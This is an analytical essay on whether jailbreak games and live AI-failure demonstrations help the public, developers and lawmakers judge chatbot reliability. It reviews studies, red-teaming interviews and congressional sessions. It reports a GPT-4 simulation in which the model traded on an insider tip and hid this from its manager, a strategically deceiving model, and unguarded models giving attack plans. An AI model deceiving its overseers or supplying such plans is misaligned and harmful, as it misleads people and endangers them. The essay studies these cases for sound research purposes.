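| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91* | −0.09 → 0.04* |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24* |
| Tetris, 2020 | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
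| Bad News, 2021 | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20* |
| Tetris, 2021 | 56 | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |

In the two studies with a control group, Bad News players became more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. Players in the 2019 study did get better at this, but only slightly. The true headlines in that study were also about widely reported events that players already believed, so the game was unlikely to make them doubt those headlines.

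The extra suspicion didn't always last. In the 2021 experiment shown in the table, it had disappeared nine weeks after the game. In another experiment from the same paper, it lasted 13 weeks, but those participants had rated the same headlines repeatedly.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent replication in which four teams of Canadian students tested 353 people, using eight true tweets where an earlier study had used three. Playing Bad News reduced belief in false tweets (*d* = 0.58), but it reduced belief in true ones almost as much (*d* = 0.51). Participants' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change.

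An apparent exception was a study in India, where 1,002 participants became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. So Bad News doesn't reliably make people more suspicious either, and some of the differences between studies probably come from the handful of headlines each one used.

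Seabrooke and colleagues suggest reasons why the game Bad News might fail to teach discernment, and two of these reasons also apply to attack games. The first is that Bad News gives players little practice at recognising true news, just as an attack game gives them little practice at recognising good answers. The second is that it teaches warning signs that true news can share, since reputable newspapers publish polarising stories too. Players who learn to treat a chatbot's confidence as a warning sign have the same problem, because chatbots sound confident whether they are right or wrong.

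### Feedback on true and false headlines

The game's designers and their colleagues responded by adding a short exercise at the end, in which players judged true and misleading headlines and were told whether they were right. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments with about 500 people. Everyone played Bad News, and some also got feedback. A week later, those who had received feedback rated true posts as more reliable than the others did. In most versions of the exercise, they also rated false posts as less reliable.

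The change was most striking in Harmony Square, a similar game. Without feedback, players' ratings on a seven-point scale fell by 0.38 points for misinformation and 0.36 for real news, which is close to pure blanket distrust. With feedback, ratings fell by 0.19 for misinformation and rose by 0.77 for real news. Players who wrongly called a real headline misleading saw the message "sometimes a headline is just a headline". Leder and colleagues could not randomly assign these players, so they compared people who played in different months, and other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

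Seabrooke and colleagues call the improvement in discrimination negligible. That description is fair for one large test of Bad News, where the effect was 0.06 standard deviations, but the effect in Harmony Square was 0.39. None of the experiments tested the feedback exercise without a game, so the exercise may produce all of the benefit.

Leder and colleagues also think that critics exaggerate the danger of suspicion, because someone whose rating of a true headline drops from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still believes it. This is a reasonable point about news, where a small loss of confidence may change nothing. But a chatbot user often has to decide whether to act on an answer, and a similar drop could change that decision.

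Two pooled analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation made people stricter but did not improve their discrimination. It also found that feedback had no significant effect but that paying people improved their discrimination.

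In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds the first of these analyses impressive but notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's fake headlines share some unrealistic giveaway, participants could learn to spot it without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not solve that problem. Stafford still became more inclined to think that inoculation works, but the results from Graham's and Seabrooke's teams are a reason to be less swayed by the analysis.

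*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes that students should experience AI failures for themselves because being told about them is not enough. It cites the game Bad News as evidence that taking part builds stronger resistance. The proposal may be right, but Bad News is weak support for it while researchers disagree about whether players learn discernment or suspicion.

The harm done by extra suspicion also depends on how sceptical people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that people already err towards scepticism about news, since they are better at recognising false stories than true ones. Some chatbot users are too trusting instead. Li and Steyvers' participants at first accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, so even a crude increase in suspicion might have helped them.

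### People who already know AI

Suspicion can be hard to tell from discernment in real data. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. People with AI experience switched to wrong advice less often than others did (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also switched less often to right advice (47.1% against 51.0%).

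If switching to right advice counts as *H* and switching to wrong advice as *F*, the experienced group had a *d′* of 0.39 and a *c* of 0.27, compared with 0.27 and 0.11 for the others. It was therefore more suspicious and perhaps slightly more discerning. However, the researchers did not test either difference in switching for statistical significance. In their model of all cases where the AI disagreed with the participant, experience by itself had no significant effect on switching (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.50).

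Experience with AI made a significant difference when the AI explained its prediction in a paragraph of text. Inexperienced people switched to the AI's advice 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For experienced people, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The significance test covered how often people switched, not how well they chose, so it confirms only that experienced people were more suspicious. Their experience was familiarity with AI rather than practice attacking it, so a jailbreak workshop might have a quite different effect.

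### Why a bad first impression can last

Blanket distrust may persist if it leads people to stop using a reliable chatbot, because they then miss the accurate answers that could correct their distrust. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on any stove again, even a cold one.

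Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong. A thousand people each ask it five questions and check the answers, and anyone who finds two or more mistakes stops using it. About 81 people will stop, believing on average that the chatbot is wrong 42% of the time. Of the other 919, about 590 saw no mistakes and trust it too much at first, and about 330 saw one mistake and trust it too little. By the time these 919 people have each asked 100 questions, they will have corrected their first impressions, and their average estimate will be very close to 10%. The 81 who stopped will never correct theirs because they don't see any more answers.

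Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this can happen even when people don't quit altogether. If the 81 disappointed users had cut back to ten more questions each, their average estimate would have fallen only to about 21%.

Nobody in this example is irrational or especially timid. Denrell and March offered the mechanism as an alternative to explaining caution by people's character. Because of this mechanism, a survey of everyone who has tried a chatbot could find excessive distrust on average even if each person reported their own experience honestly.

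A jailbreak demonstration could start the same process with a failure the person would never have seen in ordinary use. Someone who sees a chatbot leak a password and then stops using it will not find out how good its translations are. But the effect requires people to stop or cut back, and many keep using chatbots they distrust. It also requires that people who keep using a chatbot learn how reliable it is. The 919 people in the example checked every answer, but users who check nothing may come to trust a chatbot more because they don't notice its mistakes.

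### Fear without a remedy

People who keep using a chatbot they think is dangerous may have become fatalistic, and research on frightening health messages suggests how a demonstration could encourage this. In a 2000 meta-analysis of fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by scaring people), Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with a remedy that people believed would work and felt able to carry out. When the remedy was weak, they produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning. Witte proposed that people try to control the danger if they see a way to do so, and otherwise try to control their fear.

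By this account, what viewers can do about a failure matters as much as how alarming it is. A member of the public who watches a chatbot invent a court case can look up the next case it cites. An office worker who sees a prompt injection can refuse to let an AI agent read strangers' emails. A chatbot explaining how to make a weapon is the most frightening of the three demonstrations, and a member of the public can do almost nothing about it, though a legislator has more options. This assumes that people react to AI much as they do to health risks, which Witte and Allen's analysis cannot show.

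Fatalism can also build up without a frightening experience. In 2016, Brian Stanton and colleagues at NIST described "security fatigue", a weariness with the constant demands of computer security. They interviewed 40 people about their online habits, and more than half alluded to fatigue without being asked about it. Participants spoke of resignation and loss of control, and some avoided security decisions altogether. A single workshop makes few demands, so daily warnings under every chatbot answer seem more likely to cause this kind of fatigue.

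The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow and colleagues, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Resigned people still care about the problem and may well understand it, so teaching them more about how a system can fail them won't necessarily make them less resigned.

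Something similar to digital resignation may be happening with AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, more than half of US adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. This falls short of fatalism as defined here, because a person can have no say over whether their bank uses AI and still check what a chatbot tells them.

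An attack game could plausibly make players fatalistic. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a player may be right to conclude that a determined expert can probably break any chatbot. But the player might then wrongly infer that all chatbots are equally easy to break, or that checking an answer is a waste of time.

The main studies of people attacking or probing chatbots, by Yu, Tolsdorf, Kim and their respective colleagues, did not measure fatalism, so they do not show whether these exercises lead to it. Participants' reports sound more like alarm. More than half of Yu and colleagues' participants called for stronger security and regulation, which would make little sense if they thought failures were unpreventable. Kim and colleagues' participants were distressed but said they had become more vigilant, and people in Smith and colleagues'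 DISARM experiment became less willing to act on AI advice without double-checking it. Still, people can call for regulation or promise to double-check without changing their behaviour, and none of these studies tracked how often participants checked AI advice in everyday life.

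## What demonstrations do for developers and policymakers

Someone who only uses a chatbot can respond to a jailbreak demonstration by checking its answers more often or relying on it less. Developers can also change the system, and policymakers can change the rules that developers work under. To do this well, developers need to know which inputs cause failures and whether a fix works, and policymakers need to know how much harm a failure could do and how much of that harm a law would prevent.

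### What developers learn from attackers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people who posted most about breaking language models and asked each of them who else to interview. Participants included research scientists, an artist, a professional penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did not want to do harm, and many attacked models out of curiosity or for fun.

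Hobbyists published new failures within hours of each release by a big company. Developers used the best-known collections of these failures to find weaknesses in their own models.

The attackers often couldn't explain why an attack worked. Some called their inputs spells, and one compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete". A developer who receives such an attack can learn much more from it than the person who found it, by running it a thousand times to measure how often it works and testing it again after a fix.

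None of the participants said they only attacked models. When they wanted a recipe or help with vocabulary, they judged the answer by whether it was useful or saved time. So experienced attackers can apparently separate attacks from ordinary use when they judge a model, although Inie and colleagues did not compare the participants' beliefs about either with measured failure rates.

Researchers also collect attacks into datasets and run them against new models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Public jailbreaks had drawn some of them into the work. One had seen Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery, and another had watched forum users discuss how to "tame" a chatbot.

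Red-teaming datasets leave out much of what happens in a jailbreak. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked with single messages, although participants thought that red teaming should also cover longer conversations. Single-message tests would miss an error that carries over into later answers, as the TrustCon history tutor's error about Freud did. Ten participants reused other people's datasets, along with the original creators' judgements of what counts as harmful. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook who the user is and where the system will be used.

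These interviews mostly describe academic research. Fifteen participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Large AI companies may test their models quite differently.

### What a builder's own tests miss

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 university educators who built chatbots for an online course about AI. The educators wrote instructions for an existing model, such as telling a maths tutor never to give the final answer. The platform stored every conversation, so the researchers could compare what the educators had tried with what users later did. They analysed 17,407 messages, including those in 902 conversations between users and the 36 chatbots that reached them.

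The researchers listed every type of request that users made of each chatbot. Builders had already tried 91% of the routine types but only six of the 23 adversarial ones (26%), which included asking for answers, asking the chatbot to write an assignment and attempting a jailbreak.

This mattered most for tutoring chatbots that gave away answers. Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures in users' conversations but only 4% of those in builders' tests. In 92% of the users' cases, the builders had already written a rule against direct answers into the chatbot's instructions, but few had tried to break it. Users asked eight of the chatbots for answers, and builders had tested this on two.

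Chatbots whose builders tested them more did not fail less often (a correlation of 0.05). With only 36 chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4, so extra testing may have helped a little. But there is a simple reason why more of the same tests might not help. Suppose a tutor fails on 5% of routine messages and on 60% of requests for the answer, and a fifth of students' messages are such requests. Its failure rate in use is

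0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

A developer who sends only routine messages will estimate the rate at about 5%, and sending another thousand will only make the developer more confident in that wrong estimate. Sending ten messages that ask for the answer would almost certainly expose the problem.

For these builders, ordinary use and attack can be hard to tell apart. A student who wants the answer to a homework question isn't a hacker, but any AI tutor will encounter such students every week. Practice at breaking rules is therefore much more relevant to a builder than to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's summary of a lease.

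Xiao and colleagues suggest that builders run one test conversation for each type of attack found in earlier users' conversations. That would be a big improvement, but one test is too few to rule out a failure. A builder would need nine test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 30% of conversations.

The study is the best evidence that demonstrations could teach developers something useful, because it identifies a specific thing they fail to try. But it does not show that an attack workshop would make builders test better. All the educators took the same course, which taught them to evaluate AI's answers, and the researchers had no record of how they tested before it. An AI model also sorted the messages into types, and its agreement with a human checker was good but not perfect.

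### Demonstrations around summits and elections

In October 2023, a week before the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise intended to inform the debate. The participants were 40 postgraduates in health and climate science rather than officials. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, they took less than two hours to collect 260 responses from Llama 2, most of which contained apparent misinformation. Some of it required no attack, as when a participant playing a well-meaning member of the public asked about long COVID and the model replied that there was no such thing.

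The organisers surveyed participants before and after the exercise. Although participants had just spent two hours producing misinformation, they reported less concern about scientific misinformation in their fields and more confidence in using LLMs for their own research. However, the Royal Society gives no figures for these changes, and the exercise had no comparison group. Tolsdorf and colleagues also found that trust rose among people who probed a chatbot.

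Participants also felt more able to generate harmful misinformation, so the organisers suggest that malicious use may be easy to learn. This is weak evidence because people's confidence often grows faster than their skill. The written summary came out in May 2024, six months after the summit.

Delegates at Bletchley Park saw other demonstrations, including one by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio. The model traded illegally on an insider tip and then hid this from its simulated manager. Nobody had told it to break the law, but the researchers had designed the situation to put it under pressure.

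In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought election officials and AI researchers together to rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The raters judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate. Because nobody was trying to break the models, this figure is closer to an ordinary failure rate than the results of an attack game are. But the organisers chose the questions, and Meta objected that the testers had used a developer interface instead of a public chatbot. The project measured the models' accuracy but not the officials' expectations, which it could have measured by asking them to guess the error rate first.

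### Demonstrations to Congress

In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held a hands-on exhibition in a House office building with teams from 14 universities. According to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), visitors could see for themselves how AI can design bioweapons and seize control of armed drones. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes an MIT student team's demonstrations of automated phone scams and a model that deceived people strategically.

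The Center for AI Policy also ran an exercise in which directors of 911 call centres practised responding to deepfakes and other AI-generated threats. This was closer to job training than the exhibition, because the directors rehearsed decisions they might have to make.

NCITE's demonstration on 22 April 2026 was open to all House members. Lawmakers typed questions about attacks and explosives into models without refusals and got detailed answers, according to NCITE (2026). The organisers also compared two models' responses to a request for a plan to attack Washington's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, while the one without refusals gave step-by-step instructions. The models' names were not disclosed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's page.

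In May 2026, Anthropic showed the same committee its Mythos model, which it had held back from general release because of the model's hacking ability. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describes a live demonstration of how the model finds flaws in software. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, later said that Anthropic had told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts. He said the model did so and could then fix the weakness. The demonstration showed the model's ability rather than a jailbreak, but lawmakers discussed the two in much the same terms.

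### What officials said and did afterwards

Attendance is a poor measure of what people learned, and the figures for the April session are missing. Published accounts name six House members who attended, all Republicans, although the committee calls the event bipartisan. People who speak to reporters as they leave may also be the ones the session impressed most.

House members said the session gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said the models needed guardrails. Representative Andy Ogles was struck by how many of the tools were easily available and thought this made it more likely that the wrong person would get one.

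Ogles's conclusion follows fairly well from the demonstration. Pfluger's is harder to act on. A law requiring companies to add guardrails would not have stopped these models from answering, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails. He may have meant something broader, such as limits on which models companies can release for download.

It is also unclear whether the demonstration caused the alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on their new hacking-capable models that same week. Lawmakers at a House Oversight roundtable with executives and academics worried about AI without seeing a model fail. They raised a wider range of problems, including AI-generated pornography, energy use and military systems that might refuse to take lethal action, according to the website of Rep. Min's office.

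A committee aide told GovExec that the Mythos demonstration had instead reinforced the urgency of getting advanced American models to federal agencies, so that they could fix weaknesses before enemies found them. Garbarino agreed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), he also wanted guardrails and testing but did not want to slow AI down.

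The same committee talked about guardrails after seeing a counterterrorism centre's demonstration, then about giving agencies access to a company's product after seeing that company's demonstration. Both conclusions may be right, but they match the presenters' concerns closely enough to suggest that officials learn what the presenters want to teach them.

No study has measured whether demonstrations make officials better calibrated about AI failures. No one has published a comparison of what members of Congress expected before and after these demonstrations, or of their expectations with measured failure rates.

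### A jailbreak that officials heard about by phone

The quickest government response followed a jailbreak that officials apparently learned about in conversation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards against hacking and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By the following evening, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline for everyone.

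Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that people could get the same results from other available models. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. If Anthropic was right about the other models, removing one does little good. One successful jailbreak cannot show whether it was right, because that would require putting the same requests to the other models and comparing the answers.

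The ban also had causes other than the jailbreak. The government and Anthropic had already quarrelled over military uses of the company's models and over which foreign companies could use Mythos. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Access returned about two weeks later, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had added a filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The report of a failure therefore gave the developer a specific problem to repair and led to a figure for how well the repair works. But that figure covers only this technique, and someone who keeps trying may still get through.

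While the ban was in force, the two sides reportedly discussed a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Such a framework would have been more useful before 11 June, because officials had no agreed criteria and had to decide within a day how much one failure mattered.

Congress, too, seems to have responded to an event that was not a staged demonstration. In July 2026, two House members introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to suspend dangerous AI systems. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The timing makes it harder to argue that legislators act only on what they have seen firsthand, though it does not prove that the incident caused the bill.

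### The case for showing a failure live

Garbarino made the best argument for live demonstrations. He said Congress is slow and usually reacts after something has gone wrong, and that anybody who watched these models at work would understand "that we need to act soon". A demonstration lets legislators react to a failure before it hurts anyone. It can also compete for their attention when a technical report may go unread.

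A live comparison can also explain an idea that is difficult to grasp from a definition. NCITE calls a model "abliterated" when someone has disabled its ability to refuse, and seeing one model refuse a request that another answers makes this clear in a minute. Legislators who type their own questions can also check that the presenter has not rehearsed every answer.

These are good reasons to think that demonstrations hold attention and help people understand what can go wrong, but much weaker reasons to think that they help people judge how likely or harmful a failure is. The table lists what demonstrations of three failures or abilities could establish and what officials would still need to know.

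| What officials saw or heard about | What it could establish | What a decision also required |
|---|---|---|
| Models without refusals planning attacks | Such models exist and will answer | Whether the plans would work, and whether they add anything to a web search |
| Mythos emptying a bank's accounts | The model can exploit a serious weakness | How often it succeeds, and against which defences |
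| A jailbreak of Fable 5 | The safeguards had a gap | Whether rival models give the same help |

Garbarino asked one of the April models how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it answered in under three seconds. The speed impressed him, but the model would have produced a useless plan just as quickly. Although nobody would want to publish the assessment, an expert in protecting politicians could have told the audience whether the advice was any good.

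### Who chooses the failure

Each presenter had an interest in the outcome. The Center for AI Policy exists to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. NCITE studies how terrorists use new technology, and the Department of Homeland Security funds its work. Anthropic was showing a product it wanted federal agencies to use while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. These interests don't make the failures fake, and people with no stake in a subject rarely give demonstrations on Capitol Hill.

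An audience learns little about a chatbot's reliability from a successful attack if the presenter would have found one anyway. Suppose a presenter tries 200 attacks beforehand and shows the audience one that worked. The presenter will almost certainly find one whether 2% or 20% of attacks succeed, so the example should hardly change the audience's view of which rate is correct.

A legislator would learn far more if they picked an attack at random from the presenter's list and it worked on the first attempt. That result is ten times as likely with the weaker chatbot as with the stronger one. If the legislator initially thought the two chatbots were equally likely to be on the screen, they should then be about 91% sure that it was the weaker one.

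NCITE let members choose their own questions, but only after it had chosen models that would not refuse. If it had named the models, other experts could have checked how capable they were and how many people used them. NCITE may have withheld the names to avoid advertising the models, which is a fair reason, but it left the audience relying on the presenter's choice of models.

Presenters also do not control how others retell a demonstration. In June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) described Garbarino's experiences. It presented the kidnapping plan as part of Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos, though the quotation it relied on referred only to an "unspecified model". The episode closely matches the April session, in which a model without refusals answered the same question. The article gave the time as 30 seconds instead of three, and readers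 could easily have concluded that a leading company's model had planned the kidnapping with its safeguards on.

The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026) is an entry on the April session in a database of AI incidents and hazards. According to its summary, researchers staged the demonstration with safety mechanisms disabled. Someone who only counts the entries would miss that explanation and count a workshop for legislators as something AI had done in the real world.

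## How to design and test a demonstration that improves calibration

Several of the problems described so far are fairly easy to fix. Nobody has tested these fixes on a jailbreak demonstration, so the case for each rests on arithmetic or on research in other fields.

### Changes to the session

The easiest change is to have participants predict in writing, before they start, how many of 100 ordinary questions the chatbot will get wrong and what share of the group's attacks will succeed. *Classroom demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of a similar approach in a physics course with 133 students. For each of seven demonstrations, some students watched and heard an explanation, some did the same after predicting the outcome, and some saw no demonstration. On a test at the end of the semester, students who had seen no demonstration explained the physics correctly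 22% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had watched without predicting and 30% for those who had predicted first. Predicting took about two extra minutes.

The benefit of forecasting may not carry over from physics demonstrations, which have one correct outcome, to chatbots, which fail only some of the time. But forecasts would at least show whether people arrived too trusting or too suspicious. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a working precedent. In this online game, players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer an ordinary question correctly. At the end, they learn whether they were over- or underconfident and how they compare with other players.

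Organisers should also show the whole group's attempts alongside its successes, because the pooled success rate can be accurate even when most players' own rates are not. This requires some software to log attempts, and it makes for a less striking headline than reporting only that the group broke the model.

Participants need a random set of ordinary tasks to learn how often a model fails in ordinary use, because counting attacks doesn't measure this. They should judge each answer before learning whether it was right. If 5% of answers are wrong, about 36% of people who see 20 answers will see no mistakes, so each person should get different tasks. A group of 20 would then judge 400 answers, and the failure rate they observe would usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate. The drawbacks are that someone has to write and check hundreds of questions, and that much of the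 session is spent on an activity less exciting than jailbreaking.

A demonstration needs to tell people the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between the two assistants.

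Using several systems of different strength would make it harder for participants to conclude that all AI is equally easy to break. But it leaves fewer attempts for each system, and every participant may fail against the strongest. The organiser would then have to explain that a run of failed attempts proves little.

That explanation belongs in a debrief on what the results do not show. Participants should take home a written copy, since CATLR's *Effective In-Class Demonstrations*, a guide for university teachers, cites a study in which about 40% of students could not remember a demonstration's outcome the next day. The debrief can probably be short. When Crouch and colleagues added a discussion after the prediction and demonstration, it took another eight minutes and raised the share of correct explanations only from 30% to 32%. A debrief may matter more after an attack game, though, because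 participants have just seen a misleading sample of failures and those students had not.

Participants also need to practise a precaution, such as opening the source behind a citation or approving each email before an AI agent sends it. This takes time away from demonstrating attacks, but people who leave with only a frightening example may decide that nothing can be done.

### Whether scoring forecasts improves them

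A score alone may not teach people to make better forecasts. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants picked the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. Some received a score after every answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after every block of questions. Calibration did not improve in this group or among people who learned only whether they were right.

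Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, had more success with 84 students who judged which of two periods a work of art came from. After 100 judgements, an experimenter spent a few minutes with each student in one group, going over a graph of that student's stated probabilities and actual results. On difficult pictures, this group's overconfidence fell from 19 to 11 percentage points.

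A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history. Its share of correct answers on difficult pictures rose from 57% to 71%, but its overconfidence did not fall, and on easy pictures its overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. A workshop that explains how chatbots fail could likewise make people better at spotting failures but also overconfident that they can.

Training can also make people less confident in general. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a course of three to four hours. Afterward, the analysts were less overconfident when estimating ranges but even more underconfident on true-or-false questions.

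The most encouraging results come from forecasting tournaments on world politics. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. Mellers et al. found that training and teamwork improved calibration and discrimination. However, these volunteers kept forecasting for months, which workshop participants won't do.

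Together, these studies favour explaining how to forecast and going over people's own results with them, but a single session is too short to review many results. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that researchers often need 100 or more judgements to estimate one person's miscalibration. Someone who is perfectly calibrated at 80% could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 out of 20 answers right. An organiser can therefore tell the group whether its forecasts were too high, but should be wary of telling an individual the same about theirs.

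### What Safety Nudges suggests about measures

*Safety Nudges* tested a browser extension with 45 frequent chatbot users. The extension used a second AI model to check each answer for problems such as invented facts and flattery. It recorded problems silently for a week, then displayed them for a week. It flagged about 44% of answers each week.

The different measures give quite different impressions of what the warnings did.

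| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trust in chatbots, out of 5 | 3.27 → 3.20, not significant |
| Perceived correctness of answers, out of 5 | 4.07 → 3.87, significant |
| Said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms | 44 of 45 people |
| Later described more caution, closer scrutiny or lower trust | 27 of 45 people |
| Asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after a flagged answer | 8.7% with hidden flags, 10.8% with visible ones, not significant |

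Overall trust may have stayed level partly because the question was ambiguous. Twenty-six participants had both the chatbot and the warning tool in mind when they answered it. Some felt safer because the tool was checking, and one said that a message reporting no issues "makes me trust the information more". Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the warnings were visible, which suggests that a warning tool can lead people to check less themselves.

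People's accounts of scrutinising answers more closely are not conclusive either. The study had no comparison group, and before asking people to explain their trust, the researchers reminded them whether their rating had risen, fallen or stayed the same. It also did not establish whether people scrutinised wrong answers more than right ones.

Researchers testing a demonstration should therefore ask participants about individual answers and record what they do with them, with general trust as a secondary question. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), for example, participants' confidence in the AI was unrelated to the accuracy of their work. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions they made jointly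 with the model.

### A trial with five groups

A randomised trial could separate the effects of playing, watching and reading. Researchers would assign adults at random to these groups:

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Players | Attack two chatbots and judge a set of ordinary answers |
| Watchers | Each watches a recording of one player's entire session |
| Readers | Read the measured failure rates of the same chatbots, in ordinary use and under attack |
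| Players with rates | Do the same as the players, then read the failure rates |
| Unrelated task | Spend the same time on a puzzle that does not involve AI |

Each watcher sees exactly what one player saw. If the player broke a chatbot on 3 of 20 attempts, the watcher sees the same 3 successes and 17 failures in the same order. Any difference between the two groups' average beliefs must therefore come from choosing and typing the attacks, including any extra attention this brings, rather than from seeing different results. Comparing players with people who watch a polished film of successful jailbreaks would make it impossible to tell these two explanations apart.

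Researchers can also use the watchers to test how much the sample of attempts affects people's expectations. Skilled players see more successful jailbreaks, but they may already hold different beliefs about AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning recordings to watchers at random. If watchers who see more successes then expect more AI failures, the sample must have caused the difference.

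Organisers could compare players with readers to learn whether a game is worth running when they could hand out a page of figures instead. Comparing readers with players who also get the figures would show whether playing adds anything to knowing them. The group given an unrelated task would show changes that happen without any lesson, such as those caused by answering the same questions twice.

Forecasting beforehand may itself teach people something, as it did in the physics course. Researchers could ask only a random half of each group to forecast first and check whether that half does better.

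### Outcomes

The trial needs one Brier score for predictions of ordinary failures and another for predictions of failures under attack. Participants would state the probability that each of 50 chatbot answers is wrong. They would also state the probability that an attacker of a given skill jailbreaks a given chatbot within 20 attempts, in cases whose outcomes the researchers already know.

Stone and Opel explain how to split a Brier score into parts:

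Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, which participants cannot affect. Ben gave every answer a 60% chance of being wrong, but only 20% were, so he scored 0.16 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.32. Ana scored about 0.003 − 0.093 + 0.16 = 0.07. Unlike the total score, the separate terms show which skill a person lacks.

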